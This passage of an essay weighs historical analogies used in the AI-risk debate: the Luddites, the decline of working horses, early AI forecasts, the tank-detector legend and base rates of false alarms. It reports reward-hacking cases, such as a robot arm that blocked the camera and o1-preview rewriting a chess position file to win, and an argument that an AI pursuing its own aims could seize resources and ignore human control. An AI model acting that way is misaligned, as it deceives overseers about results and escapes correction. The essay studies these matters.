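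The letters support Randall's account. In March 1812 "Ned Ludd Clerk" told a Mr Smith, who finished cloth near Holmfirth, to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" within about a week, or three hundred men would come and destroy them and might burn his buildings too. The Yorkshire Luddites chose their targets carefully, but they chose them by the type of machine. James Brook of Honley had recently bought one shearing frame and had taken it apart for fear of an attack. The Luddites smashed it anyway and left all his hand shears undamaged.

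Merchant's essay quotes the Luddites' wish to put down only "the machinery hurtful to commonality". The phrase is genuine and comes from the same letter to Smith. There it refers to the shearing frame, which the Luddites told Smith to remove, not to use more fairly.

The best evidence from Yorkshire for Merchant's argument is a proposed tax of sixpence a yard on cloth finished by machine, which the historian E. P. Thompson describes in *The Making of the English Working Class*. The tax would have supported croppers while they looked for other work, and some might have accepted the frames on those terms. But by 1812 the croppers had lost in Parliament, and mill owners such as William Cartwright and William Horsfall did not intend to bargain.

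In Lancashire and Cheshire the target was the power loom, which by 1811 could weave coarse calico at a profit. An informer reported that the weavers were "determined to do away with those steam looms". "General Justice" wrote to the Stockport manufacturer Thomas Garside, disclaiming any wish to harm him but promising to "Destroy both Dressing Machines and Steam looms, Let Who Will be the Owners". The objection was to the machines, whoever used them. On 24 April 1812 rioters burned a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

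The Lancashire riots were also about food and politics. Crowds seized provisions in several towns, and two men dressed as women led one group as "General Ludd's wives". Seven people died in the fighting with troops after an attack on a mill at Middleton, and only two of them worked in cotton. The others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, whose trades the loom did not threaten.

So the newer version overcorrects. No group of Luddites opposed technology in general, since they all earned their living with tools and machines. But those in Yorkshire and Lancashire wanted certain machines gone, and there is little sign that better wages for the machines' operators would have satisfied them. NPR also blurs regional differences, but in the opposite way, when it describes the original Luddites as smashing "automated power looms", which is accurate for Stockport but not for Nottingham,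 where the name began.

### The law, the troops and the gallows

UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act* imposed the death penalty from 20 March 1812 for destroying stocking or lace frames, or machinery in mills that prepared yarn for them. It did not cover shearing frames or power looms, and it was due to expire on 1 March 1814. Many accounts describe Parliament's response more broadly, as making it a capital crime to break a machine. During the debates one MP pointed out that Parliament had already made similar offences in the woollen, silk and cotton trades capital.

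Since 1788, breaking a stocking frame had carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Opponents of the new bill objected, in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, that nobody had ever brought a prosecution under the old law. Sir Samuel Romilly, a campaigner against the death penalty, also asked whether any member knew the cause of the riots. He said it could be malice against the masters or a determination to destroy machines that reduced the need for labour, and he wanted a committee to find out. The government refused an inquiry, so Parliament passed the law without settling the cause, on which the two versions still differ.

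The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham between 14 November and 9 December 1811. The Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, said this was the largest force ever used against a local disturbance. By May 1812 the generals commanded about 7,000 men around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire, besides local militia. The popular claim that these troops outnumbered Wellington's army in Spain and Portugal is true of the force he first took there in 1808, but his army was several times larger by 1812.

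The best-known executions took place at York in January 1813, when a special court had seventeen men hanged. The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 applied to none of their crimes. Three had murdered Horsfall, whom they shot as he rode home from market in late April 1812. Five had attacked Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers fatally wounded two of the attackers. The other nine had robbed houses of arms or money. The National Archives mentions the 1812 law and the seventeen deaths in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that the men died for breaking frames.

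Merchant writes that the state hanged "scores" of Luddites. Adding the executions at Lancaster, Chester and Leicester between 1812 and 1817 brings the total to about thirty-five, so "scores" is a slight exaggeration.

### What happened to wages

Lord Lauderdale opposed the 1812 bill, but he agreed with the Lord Chancellor about machinery. He told the Lords that nothing could be more certain than that improved machines soon increased the demand for labour in the trades that adopted them.

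He was wrong about the croppers. Thompson quotes figures showing that between 1806 and 1817 the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72, and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work, 1,445 had only part-time work, and fewer than one in four were fully employed. These figures come from the croppers' side and may be exaggerated, but the craft did disappear.

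The decline of cotton weavers was more complicated. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that a handloom weaver earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805, about 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. Prices fell too, but by much less. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, against more than 200,000 handloom weavers, so the early fall in pay must have had other causes, such as the war and the influx of new workers into an easily learned trade. Machines became the main threat later, when the number of power looms passed 50,000 around 1830. The weavers who burned the Westhoughton mill were right that the looms threatened them, though mostly wrong about why their pay had already fallen so far.

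Economic historians disagree about how much living standards improved for the working class as a whole. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' real wages (pay adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein, using new figures for earnings and prices, found that working-class living standards improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's 2005 series, based on building workers, rises faster than Feinstein's. Much of the dispute is about how quickly the cost of living fell after the war.

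Robert Allen, who mostly sides with Feinstein, calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, by his calculations, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Even the pessimists agree that workers did far better after the middle of the century. Machines eventually made working people richer, but a cropper who was 25 in 1812 would have been 53 in 1840, and his skill never became valuable again.

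The false-alarm argument, that the Luddites feared machines and turned out to be wrong, misstates what they feared. In their surviving letters, they demanded fair prices, bread and the removal of certain machines. The letters are about particular trades, and croppers and handloom weavers were right to be afraid. The Luddites' history does not support a forecast of permanent mass unemployment either, because other work did appear in the long run.

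### "Luddite" as an insult and a badge

In 2026 the Wall Street Journal declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", according to Stening (2026), in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, and activists in New York held a series of events without social media called "The Summer of Ludd". The sociologist Steven Vallas told Stening that "Luddism" had become "a cudgel" against critics of technology. Stening's article places the Luddites in the eighteenth century, which is too early.

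The Washington Examiner's *Luddites are winning the data center debate* (2026) applied the word to opponents of data centres after New York's governor signed a one-year ban on new large ones. About 70 per cent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built near them, and the word no longer means much if it covers all of them. David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called the claim that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". He may be right about total employment so far, but the Luddites' experience doesn't support his argument, because croppers lost their trade while total employment in Britain grew.

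The label fits people who warn of extinction even less well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists warnings of existential risk from AI, alongside resistance to job losses, as part of a possible "rehearsal of Luddism". George Pitcher, replying to the warnings of September 2026, also attributed them partly to Luddism. The Luddites feared hunger and the end of their crafts. They did not fear that a loom would pursue its own aims, because a loom does nothing until its owner sets it to work. Refuting everything the Luddites believed about stockings would not affect Hubinger's 10 per cent figure.

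Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, doesn't argue like the people who warn of extinction. *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) describes AI as the latest stage of an old power struggle in which bosses use new technology to weaken workers. When Coxon's resignation put extinction in the news, Merchant asked in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026) how much of the talk was "doom marketing", and why companies that believed in even a small chance of killing everyone were still building the technology. The second question is fair, and people who take the risk seriously ask it too. But the word "Luddite" is used for both Merchant, who suspects that the warnings are partly advertising, and Coxon, who gave up a job to make them.

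### Machines that needed more horses

In March 1812 someone signing as "An Old Weaver" published a handbill in Manchester defending machinery. The writer told colliers that a ten-horse-power steam engine "saves the food of ten horses, for the use of man". The writer meant this as good news, and it was good news for people.

The decline of the working horse has become a warning about AI. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that the role of human workers would shrink as that of horses had when tractors arrived. *More than programming?* (2023) uses horse numbers to caution against extrapolating from past experience. It reports that the number of American horses and mules increased sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. A horse in 1900 "might therefore have felt safe", it says, but the number fell to three million by 1960.

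The figures are nearly right. The US census counted about 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840, so the increase was closer to fivefold. The peak came after 1900, with 25.2 million on farms in the 1920 census. The Department of Agriculture's yearly estimates put the peak slightly earlier, at nearly 27 million in 1918. The table compares the numbers with the human population. The 1900 and 1920 figures leave out horses in towns, which would add two or three million.

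| Year | Horses and mules | People | Horses and mules per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | 17 million | 25 |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | 76 million | 28 |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 106 million | 24 |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 179 million | 1.7 |

Before 1920, then, the number of horses mostly kept pace with the number of people. The first half of the story is less dramatic than "sixfold" suggests, but it is still surprising. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, yet there were still about as many horses per American as before. The historian Matthew Lowenstein argues in his Hoover Institution paper on the obsolescence of the horse that the railways' need for horses at both ends of the line more than made up for the long trips horses no longer made.

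The collapse in horse numbers required several inventions together: lorries to replace horses in local haulage, paved roads to get farm produce to market, and tractors and combine harvesters to take over the fieldwork. Lowenstein puts the turning point at around 1920. From then on, he argues, machines could do nearly everything a horse could, and do it better, so a growing economy no longer meant more work for horses. Their numbers fell by 88 per cent in the forty years after 1920.

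Lowenstein also found people who had warned that canals, railways or bicycles would make the horse obsolete. Each warning was wrong at the time. A list of these false alarms drawn up in 1900 would have been a poor guide to what happened to horses over the next sixty years.

### Whether people could go the same way

Lowenstein argues that AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. People were fond of horses and still are, but feeding 25 million of them took a great deal of land, and once horses were no longer useful, few owners were fond enough to pay for it. An AI system that had its own aims and controlled the world's resources would face the same choice about the land and energy that people live on. Lowenstein concludes that governments should consider drastically slowing or halting advanced AI.

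A common reassurance is that people would always have something to sell to a superior AI, because in David Ricardo's theory of trade two parties gain from trading even if one is better at everything. Suppose a farmer with a tractor can still get $100 of useful work a year out of a horse, while the land that grows its feed could produce $150 of wheat. The horse is useful, but the farmer gains $50 a year by getting rid of it. Ricardo's theory implies that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the weaker party will earn enough to eat.

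Lowenstein also denies that competition between several AI systems would protect people. Competition between farmers suggests why, since a farmer who kept a team of horses out of kindness had higher costs than a neighbour who didn't.

The comparison between workers and horses has serious weaknesses. Horses offered little except muscle, and they could not learn another trade when engines supplied muscle more cheaply. People have moved into new kinds of work for two centuries, as Britain's wages after 1840 show. That record is reassuring if AI leaves some kinds of work to people, but much less so if AI can learn each new job as quickly as people can.

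Horses also own nothing and cannot vote. A person whose labour has lost its value could still live on savings, shares or a state pension, and could vote for a government that taxed the machines' owners to fund that pension. Horse numbers fell quickly when demand dropped because owners chose to breed fewer foals, and nobody controls the number of people in that way. If humans stay in control, therefore, the likely result of obsolescence is poverty and dependence for those without property, rather than extinction.

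In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that as machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Voters are protected partly because the economy stops if they stop working.

The framework knitters had even less protection. Few working men could vote in 1812. When frame-breaking became too dangerous, the knitters collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a petition to regulate their trade. The Lords rejected the resulting bill, and Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would bring such a principle before the House again.

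Modern workers can do better than the knitters because they already have the vote. Brynjolfsson advises building AI that extends what people can do instead of imitating them, which would keep their labour valuable. This is also an answer to Lowenstein, as long as people remain in charge of what AI systems do.

In Lowenstein's scenario, property and votes don't protect people, because they depend on enforcement by courts, police and armies, and an AI system could ignore or control all three. People had complete power over horses both in 1840, when horses were thriving, and in 1960, when most were gone because they had become less useful. This history is good evidence that usefulness is a poor protection for a creature in someone else's power, but it cannot show that AI will gain such power over people, which the rest of the argument still has to establish.

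## Early forecasts by AI researchers, and the tank-detector story

People who think AI risk is overblown often argue that the field's founders promised thinking machines within a few decades and didn't deliver them, so today's forecasts are probably hype too. The founders were mostly promising benefits, but the reasoning is the same as in the false-alarm argument.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who was studying AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, read many of the old forecasts in context. He found real over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, but he also found that people commonly exaggerate some of the best-known examples.

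### A summer at Dartmouth

Artificial intelligence got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and solve problems. They thought that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in "one or more of these problems".

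*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes a popular but distorted story in which the Dartmouth researchers said that one graduate student could solve computer vision, or perhaps all of AI, in a summer. The detail about the student probably comes from a different summer, in 1966, when Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a memo asking a team of summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert's plan was far too optimistic, since computers could not reliably describe everyday photographs until nearly fifty years later.

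The Dartmouth forecast was so modest that it could hardly fail, but another claim in the proposal has held up less well. McCarthy and colleagues admitted that the computers of 1955 might be too small and slow, but thought the "major obstacle" was people's inability to write the right programs. Later progress depended on both better programs and an enormous increase in computing power.

### Chess within ten years

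Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who built some of the first AI programs, did give dates. Simon delivered their joint talk in 1957 and they published it early in 1958, so people cite both years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements".

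The blog's quotation stops there, but the published sentence continues "about the characteristics of computer programs". The psychology forecast failed as published, but the shortened version was almost bound to succeed because many theories in psychology were already qualitative statements.

People usually quote the chess forecast accurately, but it came true about thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, reports Simon's remark that he had been wrong by a factor of four, though it says "a grand master" instead of the world champion. The forecast about a theorem took almost as long to come true. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Even if that theorem wasn't important enough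 to count, the forecast had come true by late 2026, when AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

AGIRecord, an online catalogue of AI predictions, lists the chess forecast as closed and incorrect, which is fair about the date. Simon, however, called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange about where they had appeared, and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). This is too generous for a set of ten-year forecasts, though he had picked the right things for computers to do.

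Simon also said that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 2020, Conversable Economist described that goal as still a considerable distance away. AI systems have come much closer since, and by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

### The Navy's perceptron

The perceptron was an early neural network, a system that adds up weighted inputs and adjusts the weights when it gives a wrong answer. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated it for the US Navy in July 1958 on a computer that learned to tell left from right after about fifty tries. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

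The quotation is accurate, but presenting it as Rosenblatt's forecast is misleading, because the expectation was the Navy's. According to the report, Rosenblatt said only that such machines were possible in principle. The report gave a date for only one prediction, that a perceptron able to read and write would be ready in about a year for $100,000. By 1960, Rosenblatt's team had built a machine that could learn to distinguish simple shapes and letters, but it was far from able to read.

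The report also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech into another language. Modern neural networks do both. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks had severe limits, and funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. Funders who thought the proof applied to all neural networks made the same mistake Simon Newcomb had made about aeroplanes.

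### Any work that a man can do

The most damaging quotation is Simon's prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980, and the prediction had still not come true in 2026.

In the original passage, Simon distinguished what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it is unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI. That seems a little generous, since "any work" is a plain phrase and the sentence begins with the word "Technologically".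 But the context does show that Simon did not expect everyone to be out of work by 1980. His list of safe jobs also still looks right in 2026, when AI can write software and prove theorems but is much less useful on a building site.

### What Minsky may have told Life

In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the "general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. According to Darrach, Minsky said the machine would reach genius level within months and that its powers would be "incalculable" soon afterwards.

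The contemporary record of these words is unreliable. Minsky vehemently denied them, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

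Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for this is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. Presenting the *Life* quotation as Minsky's words without mentioning his denial is a distortion, though nobody has settled whether he said something close to it.

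Critics can make their point without the quotation, because Minsky himself wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, moved his forecasts later over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

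| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1997 |
| Important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Not by late 2026 |
| AI substantially solved (Minsky, 1967) | About 1997, if a generation is 30 years | Not by then |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1970) | 1984 to 2004 | Not by late 2026 |

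These forecasts were badly wrong, but AI researchers did not always overpromise. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 42 per cent put human-level AI more than fifty years away. In 1977 McCarthy said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

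The early optimists were also extrapolating from very little. Simon warned his audience in 1957 that examples of successful programs were "still very few", and one he mentioned had learned to tell a 0 from an A. Forecasters in 2026 have much more evidence, but they can still be badly wrong about dates, as Good was three times. That is a good reason to doubt any particular year for superintelligence and a weaker reason to relax about the danger. If Evan Hubinger's ten years were wrong by the same factor of four as Simon's chess forecast, the period he worries about would last forty years.

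### Whether Turing laughed it off

Turing's forecasts are older than any of these. In her September 2026 column, Boran quoted his lines about machines that would "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. "Then he laughed it off," she wrote, citing his remark about the pig and the rat.

Boran has merged two talks. The lines about feeble powers and taking control are from "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951 printed in *The Essential Turing* (2004). The pig and the rat are from "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated that July. Boran does write "talks", but her "then" suggests that the lines followed one another in a single talk. The sentence about machines taking control ends "A Heretical Theory", so Turing didn't go on to laugh at it there.

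He reached that conclusion by asking his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would probably soon overtake people. They would then take control, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

After mentioning the pig and the rat in the broadcast, Turing remarked that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming something human that no machine could ever imitate. "I cannot offer any such comfort," he said. He also thought that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments".

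Boran's reading has some basis, because Turing did joke. He gave examples of the comfort people usually offer, such as the claim that a machine could never smoke a pipe or be influenced by sex appeal. Scholars disagree about how seriously he meant the rest. Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing*, calls the vision of machines in control "comic-strip stuff", but in the next sentence he credits Turing with a "profound grasp" of what computers could become. "Laughed it off" is still inaccurate, because Turing made the jokes while refusing to offer any comfort.

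Other writers have also joined the two talks. In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot follows Turing's remark that the danger would come "within the next millennium" with "And then, he said," and the line about control. This makes the broadcast sound more alarming than it was. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* uses the same line to support Sir John Turing's claim that nobody could stop an escaped AI by unplugging it.

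Turing also thought it probable that by the end of the twentieth century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult" to tell it from a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a human and a machine at once. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early, a smaller error than Simon's on chess. Only 75 of the thousand years he allowed for the danger itself have passed.

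### The tank detector

People who worry about AI have a favourite cautionary tale about a neural network built to spot camouflaged tanks. In the version Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, researchers trained the network for the US Army on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

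Yudkowsky used the story to show that a system can learn something other than what its makers intended, and he warned that it "might or might not be fact". Branwen and several others looked for a primary source for more than five years without finding one. Writers who cite a source for the story cite fairly recent retellings, which don't lead back to an original.

The oldest printed version of the full story is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, and his brother Stuart. They called it a "legend", but Hubert left out that word when he repeated the story in a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman found a promising candidate for the original study in a widely reused set of military images, but ruled it out because the Dreyfus version was published before it.

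The versions also contradict one another on almost every detail.

| Teller | What the network had to do | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus brothers, 1992 | Find tanks in a wood | Tanks mean sunshine |
| Rice University lecture, 2002 | Tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in the Gulf War | Enemy tanks are in blurry pictures |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Find tanks in a wood | Tanks mean cloud |
| Minsky, 2011 | Find tanks in a wood | One roll of film came out darker |
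| Blay Whitby, 2012 | Find tanks on an army range | Tanks mean morning shadows |

One man remembered hearing the tank story told about pigeons in 1984. Minsky told his version straight after a story he had witnessed himself. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students, and Minsky noticed that it could do this from the notes in one corner of the page. He could say whose machine that was and who had caught the mistake, but he placed the tank story only at "one of our research institutions".

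### Where the tanks may have come from

In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford trained an early network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper on the method in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the promised money then went to another group. He mentioned no embarrassing failure. The method also compared each point of a picture with its neighbours and discarded the overall brightness, so it is hard to see how the network could have relied on the weather.

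The other possible origin of the story is a question asked at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that "the story about the two pictures of a field" with and without tanks "comes from me". He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, about a network that detected tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim.

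Branwen suggests that Fredkin raised his objection at a talk on the Philco-Ford work, that people in the audience passed it on, and that someone turned the possible flaw into an actual one. In his account, the researchers couldn't easily correct the rumour because their results were secret, and later tellers invented the failed test to make the joke work.

This is a good explanation, but it depends on an email written half a century after the event, and Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the company. Nothing he wrote shows that anyone checked whether he was right. On present evidence, the story of the tank detector that failed its test is apocryphal. If Fredkin's memory is right, it began as a sensible question about an experiment that may not have had that fault.

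### Cases with names attached

The mistake in the story does happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the system learned to identify the insects by the bubbles. A map of the parts of each picture that the system relied on revealed the problem. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". In a 2017 competition to identify fish from photographs, programs could guess the species by recognising the boat.

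New legends are also forming around real experiments. In 2017, a writer described a network that accidentally learned to identify wolves by the snow behind them. Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues had built that network a year earlier, but they deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

Branwen argues that the tank story is a poor guide to AI risk even as a parable, because better data fixes the problem and the failure shows up as soon as someone uses the system. The more serious danger is a system that learns very well to pursue the wrong goal, because the problem gets worse as the system becomes more capable. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the program went in circles hitting them without finishing the race. In another OpenAI experiment, people watched a simulated robot arm on video and rewarded it when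 it seemed to succeed. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it looked successful.

Branwen's long list of such cases also needs some care. The two OpenAI cases come from the researchers who ran them, but others come from forum comments or, as one contributor admits, from second-hand accounts. One is about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Like the tank story, it is plausible and funny, so it needs checking before anyone repeats it as fact.

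In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told language models to beat a chess program that was much too strong for them, and let them run commands on the computer hosting the game. Older models such as GPT-4o generally tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, often tried to cheat without that hint, for example by rewriting the file that recorded the position of the pieces.

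In the tank story, the network failed as soon as the Pentagon tried it on new photographs. New test cases would not have exposed o1-preview, because it had found a way to get the result it was asked for rather than confusing one thing with another. Anyone who checked only the final position would have seen a won game.

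## What happens when predictions are counted instead of picked

Lord Kelvin, the tank detector and London's horse manure all entered the argument about AI because people went looking for stories to support a point. People have warned about new technology and scoffed at it for centuries, so anyone looking for a failed warning or a failed denial will find one.

Counting predictions means deciding which ones qualify, including all of them, and only then checking how they turned out. A few people have done this for forecasts of what machines would be able to do, but hardly anyone has done it for warnings of harm, which matter more in the argument over AI risk.

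### Coffee and halibut

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to an online thread that argued that because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, AI will be safe too. He compared this to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a kind of fish.

Alexander considered a better version of the argument, in which the story might be meant to suggest many needless panics, such as the one over violent video games. But people can also list dangers that almost everyone took too lightly, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. He argued that a list of panics is useful as a rule of thumb only if needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had shown this.

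He then found the same flaw in a story he had liked from his own side, Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard. One mistaken claim that something is impossible does not show that superintelligence is possible. At most, such a story refutes someone who claims complete certainty, and few people do.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers defended the coffee comparison. One took it as shorthand for the rule that most threats come to nothing when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed. Another took it as a general distrust of experts. Both are reasonable claims about frequency, which could be tested by counting cases but not by telling a story about coffee. The coffee example is also doubtful, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people organising there did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

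### What a picked story is worth

Suppose history contains 200 warnings about technology, each with a 95 per cent chance of coming true. Someone who searches for a failed warning will still almost certainly find one, because the chance that all 200 came true is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The search would also almost certainly succeed if each warning had only a 5 per cent chance of coming true. Because a story of a failed warning is almost equally likely to turn up in both cases, its likelihood ratio is about 1, and hearing it should not change anyone's view of how reliable the warnings were.

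A warning drawn at random would be much better evidence than one picked to support an argument. The draw would be 19 times as likely to produce a failed warning if 95 per cent of warnings fail as it would if 5 per cent do. Alexander also distinguishes a biased search from a fair sample, though he thinks even a fair sample of one would count for little beside the direct evidence about AI.

Someone who gives a new technology a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous should not change that estimate when a friend tells them about an earlier panic that came to nothing. The friend could have found that story whether or not the new technology is dangerous.

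Then a historian lists 200 past technologies by a fixed rule and records which ones proved dangerous and whether the people building each one warned about it. The builders warned about 12 of the 20 dangerous technologies and 18 of the 180 harmless ones, so 12 of their 30 warnings, or 40 per cent, came true. A warning is six times as probable for a dangerous technology (60 per cent) as for a harmless one (10 per cent), so it raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 6:9. If the builders of the new technology have also warned about it, the belief that it is dangerous should rise to 40 per cent.

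The table shows this result and two other possible ones.

| Dangerous technologies that drew a warning | Harmless technologies that drew a warning | Warnings that came true | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 12 of 30 | 6 | 40% |
| 12 of 20 | 108 of 180 | 12 of 120 | 1 | 10% |
| 6 of 20 | 108 of 180 | 6 of 114 | 0.5 | 5% |

These numbers are invented. In the top row, a sceptic's book about the 18 false alarms could be entirely accurate, and its readers should still become four times as worried as before. The false-alarm argument works only if the real counts look something like the bottom row, where people warn about harmless technologies more often than about dangerous ones, and nobody has published a count like that.

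### Counts of technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge the list. Fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, and Albright thought this was because the underlying technology had improved steadily for decades.

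In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy published a similar exercise. He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by three famous science-fiction writers. Among the predictions with a clear result, Isaac Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time and Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed the law about elderly scientists, 47 per cent. Robert Heinlein was right in four cases out of eleven. Karnofsky called the record "fine". These writers are a fairer sample than most because their fiction would have made them famous even if their predictions had failed. But a success rate means little unless someone also judges how hard the predictions were, since anyone can get a high score by making easy ones.

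Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the wider research on long-range forecasting in 2019 and concluded that few firm conclusions can be drawn from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and few came with a probability, so we usually can't tell whether a forecaster who missed had been 90 per cent sure or 20 per cent sure.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) used 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Herbert Simon's twenty-year prediction fits this pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked no different from amateurs', but Katja Grace later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. The error did not affect the clustering around twenty years.

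These studies counted only forecasts that something would arrive, and no denials like Simon Newcomb's, so they cannot show how often an expert who says "never" is wrong.

### When AI researchers expected things, and when they came

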